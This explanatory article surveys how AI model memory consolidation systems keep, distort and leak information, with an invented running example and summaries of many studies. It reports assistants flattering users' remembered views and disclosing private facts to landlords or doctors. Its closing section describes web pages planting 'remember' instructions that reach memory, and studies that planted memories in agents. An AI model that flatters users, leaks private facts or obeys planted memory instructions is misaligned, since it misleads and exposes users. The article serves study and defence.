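Letta, the company that develops MemGPT's successor, built the idea into its platform for developers. Several of its employees co-wrote the paper. A primary agent talks to the user while a second agent edits the same memory blocks in the background. These blocks are pieces of text that the software places in the primary agent's context window. Developers can choose how often the second agent runs (Letta, 2025). Because it edits the blocks in place, the primary agent can read them at any time without waiting for it to finish, which avoids delays but could mean that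 the primary agent answers from a half-finished revision.

The background agent can condense memories, find patterns in the user's behaviour and make inferences, according to a default description quoted in *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, a post on Letta's forum. The developer can also upload a document for it to read, and it will write the important findings into the primary agent's memory. Outside text can therefore reach the memory by design. According to *Letta*, an independent review of the code, the platform stores past conversations where the agent can search them, so some of the evidence remains available.

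### Mem0

Mem0 is an open-source memory layer that developers can add to their own assistants. In the design its developers published in 2025, a separate memory manager, rather than the assistant itself, writes the memories after each exchange. A model reads the latest messages together with a summary of the conversation and some recent context, and extracts short facts. Then the software finds the stored memories most similar to each fact, and the model chooses one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing memory, delete a memory that the fact contradicts, or do nothing.

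Mem0 would probably handle Hanne's walnut allergy better than OpenClaw's nightly run. Mem0's manager could store it on Monday, as soon as she mentioned it, whereas OpenClaw's run would store it only after at least three searches had found it. But acting this quickly means that Mem0 decides on very little evidence, before it can see whether a remark recurs, and a mistaken deletion takes effect during the same conversation.

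### The designs side by side

| Assistant and date | Reads | What starts it | How memory changes | What a person can see | Original records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Nov 2026 | Notes, transcripts, searches, existing memory | Nightly schedule | In place, after automatic checks | The memory file | Notes and transcripts stay on disk |
| ChatGPT, June 2026 | Chat history | Background process | Updates automatically | A summary | Chat history |
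| Claude Code auto memory, Sept–Nov 2026 | Current session and existing memory | Claude's own judgement; index size | In place | The memory files | Most transcripts: 30 days by default |
| Claude Code autoDream, 2026 (reverse engineering only) | Logs, existing memory, some transcripts | 24 hours and five sessions | In place | The memory files | As above |
| Anthropic's Dreams, Nov 2026 | One memory store, 1–100 transcripts | Developer's request | New store to accept or reject | Both stores (developer) | Until the developer deletes them |
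| Letta, 2025 | Conversations, uploaded documents, existing memory | Frequency set by developer | In place | The memory blocks (developer) | Searchable conversation history |
| Mem0, 2025 | Latest messages, summary, similar memories | Each exchange | In place, one fact at a time | The stored facts (developer) | Depends on the developer's application |

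## What does consolidation carry forward, and what does it lose?

Consolidation tends to keep facts that recur, and it shortens them. A fact that came up once may never reach long-term memory, and facts that do may lose their qualifiers. If the next run works from the shortened version, the losses can accumulate. In some experiments, an agent that kept rewriting its memory eventually did worse than it had with no memory, though in others regular rewriting worked well.

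### What one pass selects

OpenClaw gives nearly half the weight in its promotion score to forms of repetition. *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) instead let the model choose what to keep. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote an assistant's memory every night for ten simulated days. It was told to keep anything repeated, emotional, surprising or new, and to let one-off details fade. It also scored each item from 1 to 5. When the memory exceeded its size limit, code deleted details from the lowest-scored items first.

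Hanne's walnut allergy is more likely to be kept under these instructions than under OpenClaw's formula, because the model may treat it as important after a single mention. A less striking fact, such as the one client who wants invoices on paper, would probably be lost under either system. Repetition is a reasonable guide to what someone will ask about again, but it works badly for exceptions, which people tend to mention once and expect others to remember.

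The amount of text the model reads at once also affects what gets into memory. In *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), a model extracted facts from conversations. When it read more text per call, it either dropped the less prominent facts or merged several into one bloated entry, although its instructions forbade merging. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in Mem0, which stored one-sentence statements accurately but made too few updates to capture all the details of a longer passage.

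### What the shorter version leaves out

Suppose the assistant writes this in Hanne's daily note (the example is invented):

> 17 November. Marta, the editor, told Hanne that from January the publisher will probably pay invoices within 30 days. Sample translations will stay at 60 days, the current term for all invoices. Hanne will check with accounts.

A model then condenses it for long-term memory:

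> Publisher pays invoices within 30 days.

The entry is false, even though the model invented nothing. Consolidation dropped the starting date, the exception for sample translations and the word "probably". It also dropped the details that the information came from Marta and that Hanne meant to check it. In December, when Hanne asks the assistant to chase overdue payments, it drafts a reminder for an invoice she sent 35 days earlier, although the publisher still has 25 days to pay.

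OpenClaw's nightly run would probably keep the note's qualifications, because it copies the wording of short notes instead of paraphrasing them. But the daily note is already the assistant's summary of a conversation, so the qualifications can disappear before the nightly run starts. In Mem0 and Letta, a model writes the text of the memory.

Garg and colleagues tested whether four memory systems preserve conditions. They gave the systems short descriptions of invented people, each with one conditional rule. Sylas, for example, draws elaborate maps only when he has just finished a negotiation. The researchers then asked whether he would draw one now, after meditating. If a system had stored only "Sylas draws elaborate maps," the model would say yes. A harder version spread the rule over three sentences, and all four systems compressed too much, either changing the meaning or dropping precise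 details. In one description, Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored memories included the automatons and a motivation chart, but not the threshold.

A stronger model inside the memory system generally did not help, and it sometimes lowered accuracy because reasoning models could write long memories that cluttered the context window. Garg and colleagues designed their passages to provoke errors, so the results are better evidence of how memory systems fail than of how often they fail in ordinary use. In their simplest example, which is close to Hanne's case, a system may reduce "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts".

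*Fidelity Before Structure* (Tao An, 2026) provides the best evidence for estimating the overall loss. It compares storing short facts that a model extracted from conversations with storing the conversations themselves, cut into 512-character pieces. The rest of the system stayed the same, including the search system that found relevant items and the model that answered questions from them. The questions came from LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations between two speakers, and LongMemEval, in which each question has its own chat history of about 115,000 tokens.

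| Questions | Extracted facts | Original wording | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, main set (699) | 28.0% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| LoCoMo, about time (321) | 31.2% | 50.2% | 48.3% |
| LongMemEval, all (500) | 45.4% | 67.4% | 64.6% |
| LongMemEval, about updated facts (72) | 69.4% | 77.8% | 76.4% |

Dates were poorly preserved. The original message about Caroline joining a support group has a date attached, but the extracted fact has one only if the model recorded it. Consolidation can also drop small words that change the meaning. An instruction to use type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) "everywhere" can become a note that the user prefers type hints. In a separate test with planted facts of this sort, the software gave exactly the right answer 14% of the time when its memory was made of summaries, and 91% of the time when it retrieved the original wording.

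The difference on updated facts is small enough to be due to chance, and extraction did clearly better on artificial conversations in which each fact already fitted one of the extractor's categories. When the conversation didn't contain the answer, the model also invented one less often with extraction, though it correctly declined only 15% of such questions, against 6.5% with the original wording. Storing both kinds of text reduced accuracy little or not at all. This suggests that accuracy falls because the original is discarded, and that the summary itself does little harm.

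Some designs try to preserve the qualifications. The extraction prompt in *MemReader* (2026) has the model state any uncertainty and turn "next Friday" into a calendar date. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) gives each memory separate fields for the speaker, the tense, the source messages and whether the statement was certain or speculative. In that format, Hanne's note would keep Marta's "probably". But a second step combines these memories into longer summaries, and there the model has instructions to include only facts and no speculation. It might then leave the payment terms out, or drop the speculative label and state them as settled.

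### Secrets and mistakes that survive

Information that people would want an assistant to forget can easily end up in long-term memory. OpenClaw doesn't mask secrets in transcripts, and it favors information that comes up repeatedly, so the secrets people use most often are the most likely to be promoted. Suppose Hanne pastes the password for a publisher's upload site into a chat, and the assistant copies it into the daily note. If she asks about it on three days in three different ways, it can score as high as the template rule. Copying the note word for word preserves the password along with any conditions and dates.

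The owner can exclude channels or types of chat from the automatic process, or mark individual sessions as forgotten so that future scans skip them. Changing the policy does not erase candidates the software has already collected. Deleting the line from MEMORY.md may not remove every copy, since a saved earlier version of the file may still contain it.

Mistakes can survive as well, especially plausible ones. Zou altered 40% of the messages in each day's transcript before the nightly rewrite. When the alterations were passages and words from *Moby-Dick*, the assistant's recall stayed at 76%, the same as with clean transcripts, because the model recognised the foreign text and left it out. In the one run where Zou counted, the memory contained 112 notes marking corrupted content and no text from the novel. Recall fell to 60% when the altered messages instead contained believable wrong details,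 such as cherries in place of peaches. The memory in the run that Zou examined from this version had only one note marking corrupted content.

A correct copy elsewhere in the transcript often did not help. For 67 questions, at least one message with the right answer remained intact while another had been altered. The assistant answered only 40% of these questions correctly, compared with about 75% when the transcripts were clean. The model had stored the wrong detail as fact. A misread timetable or a false claim in a stranger's email could have the same effect.

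### Why repeated passes should be worse

Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, treat all kinds of memory reduction as one problem from information theory, called rate-distortion. The rate is the size of the memory, and the distortion is how much worse the answers become because of what is missing. The aim is to

**minimise the expected error in the answers, with memory size ≤ B**

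where *B* is the size limit. A standard result, Fano's inequality, then gives a minimum error rate:

**P(wrong answer) ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ n**

Here *n* is the number of possible answers, and *H* is the number of bits needed to pick out the right one once the question is known. If a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, *H* is 10. A memory that holds only 4 bits of that information must lead to a wrong answer at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 50% of the time, however the model words it.

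A real memory file holds far more than 10 bits, so it has room for the answer to a single ten-bit question. But it must serve every question the user might ask, and its contents are chosen during consolidation, before the question is known. Colaco and Lahjouji equate the extra memory this requires with the entropy of the question, the number of bits needed to identify it. That seems much too low. With 100 equally likely questions about 100 unrelated ten-bit facts, the entropy is less than 7 bits. Yet a memory that can answer all of them needs 1,000 bits, compared with only 10 for one written after the question arrives.

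On this account, whether losses build up depends on whether memory is reversible, meaning that the system can recover something it left out when a later question needs it. Keeping the original text in a searchable archive makes this possible. If the system instead overwrites the text with a summary, the omitted details are lost, and the next summary has only the previous one to work from. A mistake in one summary may also influence what the model keeps in the next. Colaco and Lahjouji therefore predict that with irreversible summaries, errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of passes, while reversible memory will stay about as good as it was.

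Lost facts alone would not produce that curve, because each pass would remove fewer facts than the one before. If each pass keeps a random 90% of the facts, about 35% remain after ten passes and 12% after twenty. For errors to accelerate, mistakes must also lead to further mistakes.

The paper's test shows a gap between the two designs but doesn't establish the shape of the curve. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a long document in pieces, with twelve facts spread through it. When software archived every piece and retrieved the relevant one for each question, recall stayed near 95%. When the model periodically replaced its working memory with a summary, recall was between 33% and 56%, and was lowest when it summarised most often. A model of this size summarises poorly, so a current model would probably lose less. The archive also had a large advantage because it kept the entire document.

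By this standard, OpenClaw's memory is reversible, and Claude Code's is reversible until its transcripts expire. But an archive only helps if the assistant searches it. The assistant would be less likely to make the search that could correct the false line about 30-day payment, because that line already seems to answer the question.

### How useful memories became faulty

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested repeated consolidation on a larger scale in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They are a different group from the one that studied heartbeats. The agents in this study stored lessons about how to do tasks, such as buying items from a simulated shop. Many of the tests used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another.

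In the most striking test, the researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it distil them into lessons. When it consolidated the whole set at once, it could still solve 18 of the 19. When it updated its memory after each puzzle, it solved only 10 after ten rounds, or 52.6%. (The abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but these counts show that it is roughly the success rate.)

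Part of the fall from 100% is probably a selection effect. The researchers chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. When they repeated the test ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass memory and 55.8% with streamed updates. The gap remained, but one-pass memory was also well below 100%. A wider test on 33 puzzles is more informative because its baseline is an average of ten runs:

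| GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| Memory after one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Memory after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The last fall in accuracy is much larger than the variation between runs, which was about 5 points. In the first round, average accuracy barely changed, but the model no longer solved 11 of the puzzles in any run. It must therefore have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons seem to have made it more reliable on some puzzles and wrong every time on others.

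The same rise and fall appeared elsewhere. In the simulated shop, an agent's score was 0.64 with lessons from 8 examples and 0.20 with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. The researchers also gave four more capable models full control over their own memory, so that they could inspect, revise or delete anything in it:

| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
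| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below their starting levels, but Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above its own, so it still did better with a deteriorating memory than with none. The measured declines may be larger than the real ones, because each percentage comes from only 50 puzzles, making one puzzle worth 2 points, and the best of several noisy results tends to be partly luck. In a comparison of seven published memory systems, including Mem0 and Letta, each fell from its peak in at least one setting, though the same caution applies.

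Zhang and colleagues identify three ways the lessons went wrong. One was misgrouping, where the model drew a single lesson from puzzles that worked differently. The model routinely mixed puzzle types when it had to write lessons at every step. When it could choose what to keep, it eventually collected clean examples of all six types, but this took 71 steps and 568 examples.

Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied, much as Hanne's note did. After a series of simulated science experiments, one memory contained advice to use a lighter, a fire or an oven to change a substance's state, with no exception for freezing. In the shop, one entry contained advice to keep turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable", and the agent kept turning pages. Removing that entry raised successful purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50 with one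 model, and from 18 to 23 with another.

The third problem was overfitting, in which a lesson fits the examples it came from too closely. After repeated practice on one family of puzzles, the model still solved the exact puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations.

To find out which part of the update did the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and change. They tested each version on new puzzles after 400 steps:

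| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the original records, with no consolidation | 76.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% on these puzzles without memory, so even the worst version of memory helped a little. Rewriting was harmful, but deleting entries was useful. Hiding the old entries helped because mistakes in them could no longer influence new ones, but it isn't practical. The model couldn't see what it had already stored, so it saved duplicates, which eventually overflowed the context window in tests with larger batches.

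A long context does not explain the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Better instructions recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, but they did so by advising the model to treat the memory as a tentative hint.

OpenClaw avoids many of the practices that did harm in these tests, because it consolidates only once a night and leaves unrelated entries alone. Larger batches also helped. The model's final accuracy was 59.0% when it consolidated 32 puzzles at a time, compared with 43.2% when it consolidated one at a time. Merging and replacing entries still carry some of the risk of rewriting, because a wrong decision can remove a correct entry.

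### A model trained to consolidate

The models in those tests had no special training for consolidation. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model for it in *Auto-Dreamer*. The model runs after every few sessions and takes a group of entries, some new and some that the agent has recently used. It can look up the original records behind the entries before it writes a smaller set to replace the whole group.

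The training reward depended on how well a separate agent performed with the new entries:

**reward = U(S) + α × [U(S) − average U(S with some entries removed)]**

*S* is the new set of entries, *U* is the agent's average score with that set, and *α* is a weight. The part in brackets measures whether the entries are needed. If removing some at random doesn't change the score, they were redundant and the consolidator gets no bonus. If the score rises, the consolidator loses reward.

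| Tasks | No memory | Same process, untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 30.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 28.7% | 31.4% | 41.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 44.6% | 46.6% | 52.3% |

The model was trained only on ScienceWorld, so its improvement on WebArena suggests that it learned something general about consolidation. On ScienceWorld, the best competing system reached 34.1% with a memory of about 81,000 tokens, while Auto-Dreamer used about 7,000. Consolidating every ten sessions worked better there than consolidating after every session, when there was little to compare, or after every twenty, when there may have been too much to process.

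These results are more consistent with those of Zhang and colleagues than they might seem. Auto-Dreamer replaces old entries wholesale, but it can return to the original records, so the process is partly reversible. It also waits until it has several sessions to compare.

The trained consolidator's main failure is the familiar one of losing specific details. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a lamp, but the clock and the lamp were on different desks. The untrained consolidator kept more details like these. The trained one replaced them with general advice on how to examine an object, and the agent went round in circles at the wrong desk.

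### From task lessons to personal facts

For a personal assistant, specific facts like the location of the alarm clock matter most. Hanne needs to know which publisher wants which template, rather than a general principle about publishers. Ye and colleagues describe another case, in which the agent's notes named both the crocodile and the sea turtle as the longest-lived animal. The consolidator replaced both with advice to compare the candidates. That was a good solution for a puzzle, but if the notes contained two phone numbers for Hanne's editor, advice to compare them would be useless.

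The evidence on task lessons therefore applies to some memories more than others. Misgrouping and overfitting arise when a model generalises from many examples, so they should matter less for an address or a birthday than for a preference inferred from several conversations or a workaround for a recurring problem. Tests by Garg and colleagues show that lost conditions affect both kinds of memory. Larger batches may help a model find patterns, which takes several examples, but may also make it overlook individual facts. The evidence for that second effect is mixed. In An's test, accuracy hardly changed when the model extracted facts from whole sessions instead of batches of 40 messages.

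The most direct evidence on personal facts comes from Zou's experiment, and its results with clean transcripts are encouraging. Each simulated day contained about 130,000 tokens of conversation, most of it from LongMemEval. The memory could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth. At the end, the assistant answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 14% when the memory held only the most recent messages that would fit. On questions that needed facts from more than one session, it scored 71% with consolidated memory and zero with recent messages alone.

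The assistant also applied what it had learned to new situations. One simulated user never had more than about 15 minutes at a time, but this came out only indirectly, for example when they had to leave a plant half repotted. An assistant that had picked this up would divide later tasks into short parts. With nightly rewriting, the assistant acted on such facts in 64% of tasks that resembled the original conversations and 53% of those that did not. Without nightly rewriting, it did so in 8% of each.

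Recall also showed no downward trend as facts aged from one to ten nights, whereas Zhang and colleagues found a decline. The design of the memory may explain part of the difference. Any item that Claude did not mention in its nightly edits stayed unchanged, and the size limit never forced the software to delete a whole item. The memory was also updated only ten times, while the puzzle experiments often had hundreds of updates.

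A standing memory file is a harder case. Claude Code loads at most very roughly 6,000 tokens of its index, and it may keep revising the same files for months. Zou's baseline was also weak, because it kept only the latest messages, and an assistant that could search its old transcripts would have done much better. Because the experiment left out LongMemEval's questions about time, it can't show whether "from January" would have survived in Hanne's note.

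## How does a memory file change later behaviour when nobody is attacking?

The line "Publisher pays invoices within 30 days" is still in the long-term memory of Hanne's assistant. Nobody planted it, but it can mislead the assistant until it is removed. Accurate memories can also cause trouble if the assistant applies them to the wrong question or mentions them to the wrong person. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured several of these side effects, and most also measured the benefits of memory.

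### How one sentence affects many responses

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe an assistant's memory with one equation for writing and one for use. In their version, new memories only add to the old ones. Consolidation also merges and deletes, so a more general form fits it better:

**Mₜ = C(Mₜ₋₁, Dₜ)**

**y = G(q, R(q, Mₜ))**

*Mₜ* is the memory after day *t*, *Dₜ* is that day's notes and transcripts, and *C* is consolidation. When the user makes a request *q*, *R* selects the memories that the software shows the model, and the model *G* produces the response *y*. (The equations leave out the current conversation, which also affects the response.)

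*C* uses the first day's records only once, to produce *M₁*. A response a month later depends on them only through what remains in memory after about thirty rounds of consolidation. The original conversation may be gone by then, but the sentence derived from it still affects the assistant's responses. Later evidence can correct that sentence only if consolidation detects the conflict.

A rough formula gives the number of responses that one entry changes:

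**changed responses = N × r × e**

*N* is the number of requests the user makes while the entry is in memory. The retrieval rate *r* is the share of those requests for which the software gives the model the entry, and the effect rate *e* is the share of those cases in which the entry changes the response. Suppose Hanne makes 20 requests a day and the payment line stays in MEMORY.md for 60 days. The software gives the model the line with every request, 1,200 times in total. If the line changes 1% of the responses, one sentence from November makes 12 responses wrong. A planted memory would affect later responses in the same way.

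### Always loaded or found by search

*R* returns the whole standing memory file, up to the size limit, whatever the request is. For daily notes, *R* is a search, so the result depends on what the user asked and whether the assistant searched at all.

Loading everything uses tokens on every request. In an example breakdown from OpenClaw, the files it inserts take up about 6,000 of the roughly 9,600 tokens in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent before the conversation. OpenClaw keeps these files in the stable part of the prompt, which a model provider can cache and reuse, so loading them repeatedly should cost less than sending the same number of uncached tokens. The entries still occupy the context window, and an irrelevant one could affect any response.

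Search limits that reach, but it usually selects notes by similarity of meaning, and a similar note may be the wrong one to use. Search also offers little protection against a false entry that is relevant. It would leave out the payment line when Hanne asks for a recipe but find it when she asks about an overdue invoice, the only time the line can do damage.

### Why the position of a memory may matter

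OpenClaw's *Context* lists the inserted files as part of the system prompt, along with the rules and the tools. An email reaches the model as a tool result. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over outside content, so a model may trust the same sentence more in MEMORY.md than in an email.

The software can also present memories to the model as factual. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's template from September 2025, which introduces memories as "factual and contextual knowledge about the user" that the model should take into account. When the model or the user reads an email, they can judge its sender. A memory distilled from that email may omit the sender and still be introduced as factual knowledge.

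It is unclear how much extra weight this gives a memory. A good test would put the same sentence in both places and compare the responses, but the studies below did not do this.

### Memories applied to the wrong question

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with short lists of memories, ten on average, in the system prompt. In 200 cases, some of the memories were irrelevant to the question, and a second model judged whether they had distorted the response. Another 200 tested whether the model gave in to the user's remembered views when the question called for an objective answer. In the last 100, a good answer required a memory, so a model could not do well by ignoring every memory.

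| Failure rate | Irrelevant memory distorts the response | Agrees with remembered view | Misses a useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also generated three responses to each question in the first two groups and counted a failure if any one of them was bad. A 53% rate on that measure means between 22% and 53% of single responses failed, depending on how much the failures clustered in the same cases. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

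When the researchers swapped the memories at random between cases, distorted responses were 2 to 12 times less common. Most of the distortion therefore came from memories that seemed relevant to the question, for example because they shared its broad theme. In another common error, the model assumed that a friend the user asked about shared the user's circumstances.

A search would probably find such memories too. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this by showing the model only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 60% cut distorted responses from 50% to zero and agreement with remembered views from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the filter worked mostly by hiding everything. Having another model choose the memories had smaller effects. Distorted responses fell to 31%, failures to use a helpful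 memory rose from 19% to 27%, and agreement hardly changed.

### Personal facts sent to the wrong person

An assistant that writes to other people for its user has to decide which memories to leave out. CIMemories tests this with ten invented people, each with about 147 personal facts. Models wrote messages for them to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a bank. GPT-5 played people with three different attitudes to privacy and labelled which facts each message needed and which did not belong in it. The researchers kept only the labels all three agreed on.

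| Model | Facts disclosed where they did not belong | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The middle column is a worst case because it counts a fact if the model disclosed it even once in five attempts at each of about 45 messages. In one message negotiating a lease, the model told the landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. In another, it told an emergency room about a withheld bonus of $3,500. More often, models chose the relevant subject but included too much detail about it. In messages to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also 14.3% of those it should have withheld.

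With one attempt per message, GPT-5's disclosure rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. This measure can only rise, because a disclosure cannot be taken back, and even a small risk per message adds up over months. The increase therefore does not mean that GPT-5 became less careful. Memory size had a separate effect. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more task-irrelevant facts to the memory and kept the necessary ones constant, disclosures increased but the messages were no more complete.

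Instructions to protect privacy made GPT-5 disclose less of everything, including what the recipient needed. Training may work better. In *It Takes Two* (2026), training reduced the share of facts that a small Qwen model disclosed after 48 tasks from about 26% to under 5%. But training a model for another purpose can make it worse at protecting privacy, even when that purpose is harmless, according to *Privacy Collapse* (2026).

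An assistant can also apply a user's preferences to the wrong message, a problem that *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines. Hanne likes short replies, but if her assistant applies that preference to a letter to the tax office, it may leave out the explanation she needs to give.

### Agreement with the user's remembered views

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency using two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. The researchers asked models for advice on ten conflicts adapted from an online forum, whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the person was in the wrong. Models answered with no context, with a student's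 full conversation history, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with full history | Change with distilled profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
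| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The profile is the closest of these to consolidated memory, and in three models it had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. One explanation is that distilling the conversations removes everything except statements about the user. But the profile also came with an instruction to personalise the response, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the content. If so, a developer could reduce the problem by changing the instruction. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that a profile does not always make a model more agreeable.

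Memory can also change answers to factual questions. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put irrelevant or mistaken beliefs into earlier conversations, such as a user's fondness for a city that is not the capital, and later asked a neutral question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74.3% correctly with no memory, 61.7% with the full conversations, and between 56.3% and 63.4% with seven different memory systems. Condensing the conversations therefore made little difference compared with supplying them in full.

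The same benchmark has tasks in which memory should help, and the results on these depended on the model. The small Qwen3-8B gave better personalised answers with each of the seven memory systems (46.3% to 55.3%) than with the full conversations (45.7%), but DeepSeek did worse with all seven than with the full conversations. In three of the systems, including Mem0, about 61% of Qwen's errors occurred even though the software had retrieved the relevant entry.

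One result favours consolidation that retires old entries. When Mem0 gave Qwen only a user's updated preference, 53% of its answers were right, compared with 26% when Mem0 also included the old preference. Warning the model to use memory cautiously was less successful. It helped when memory conflicted with evidence but lowered DeepSeek's accuracy on personalised tasks by 13 to 21 points.

### How a memory can become its own evidence

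Each day's records contain the assistant's responses, which depend on the memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop, in which stored text shapes the context and the model's work in that context may change what is stored. The equations so far leave out this loop because they treat each day's records as new information.

Suppose Hanne asks in December whether she can afford a new laptop. The assistant replies that she can, since the publisher pays within 30 days. That reply goes into the transcript, which the next consolidation reads. The payment term now appears under two dates, and a model could take the second as confirmation of the first, although both come from the same faulty note.

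Confidence in a claim can grow too high when an assistant's own repetitions count as new evidence. Suppose someone starts with even odds on a claim, then reads a note that triples the odds that it is true. They should now be 75% confident. If the assistant then repeats the claim in three sessions, and each repetition counts as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 3⁴ = 81 to 1, or about 99%. OpenClaw does not calculate such probabilities, but its promotion score favours notes that recur over several days.

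Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, measured a loop of this kind with no attacker. A model played 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from US census data, in 80 sessions with an assistant that either had or lacked access to summaries of earlier sessions. With access, the assistant's responses were more helpful and more consistent with what the user had said before. But by the later sessions, the accumulated summaries also revealed more about the users than they did without access, and this gap generally grew.

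The difference appeared only after the assistant had replied. Users' opening messages stated a personal attribute about equally often with memory (21.2%) and without it (20.5%), but their later messages did so more often with memory (18.5%) than without (12.1%). The assistant with memory mentioned or assumed something from an earlier session in 38% of its responses, and users mostly confirmed it or let it pass. The next summary then recorded it again. The summaries also contained guesses that the assistant had introduced and the user had never confirmed, although the model writing them had instructions to record only what the user said.

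To test whether the loop reinforced itself, the researchers removed the assistant's mentions of some attributes for ten sessions. Users' disclosures of those attributes fell 2.3 times as much as the effect on the next message alone would predict, so each mention must also have led to later mentions. Few of the repeated values were wrong, and users corrected a substantial share of those, so the loop is more a problem for privacy than for accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, but a pilot with eight people found effects in the same direction.

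OpenClaw marks recalled text when adding it to a conversation, then removes the marked passages before consolidation reads the transcript. This prevents the simplest form of the loop, in which consolidation reads a copy of its own earlier output and stores it again.

The removal presumably cannot catch the reply about the laptop, because the assistant wrote that sentence itself and the software has no reason to mark it. Consolidation also accepts candidates that originate with the assistant. If Hanne answers "good, then I'll order it", her own words seem to support the claim. The assistant may also write the payment term into that day's note, which the removal would miss because it applies only to transcripts. Such a line would still have to pass the usual gates, but a search that finds a note counts equally towards them whether the note is true or false.

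Kaneko and colleagues had the most success when they told the assistant not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. The summaries then revealed about as much as they did without memory, and the assistant kept most of the gain in quality. Removing personal details from the summaries instead lost most of the gain in consistency. The instruction suits facts such as age or income, which an assistant can often leave unmentioned. It would not help with the payment term, because the assistant needs it to tell Hanne whether an invoice is overdue.

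## How does text from outside reach the memory file?

The false payment term in Hanne's memory file came from her own conversation, which the assistant had shortened badly. Text from a stranger can also enter the file, but only if something causes the assistant to store it.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish four channels through which assistants write to long-term memory. For each, they ask what triggers the write and who decides its content. They then tried to plant memories in OpenClaw and Hermes and measured how often it worked.

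### The four write channels

The simplest way for text to reach the memory file is through an explicit instruction to remember something. When Hanne tells her assistant to remember that she likes short replies, her sentence prompts the assistant to write to the file and supplies the content. But a web page can contain the same kind of instruction. The model receives Hanne's messages and the page as one sequence of text, so it may follow the page's instruction as if she had written it.

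An assistant with a standing policy of saving useful information can write outside text to memory without a specific instruction. In early 2026, OpenClaw's system prompt included a general instruction to save relevant or important information. Under a policy like this, anything the assistant reads can trigger a write, and the model decides what to keep. Suppose Hanne asks for a summary of a newsletter that accuses a translation agency of paying late. The assistant may save the agency's name because it seems useful, although Hanne didn't ask it to and the newsletter contains no instruction to do so.

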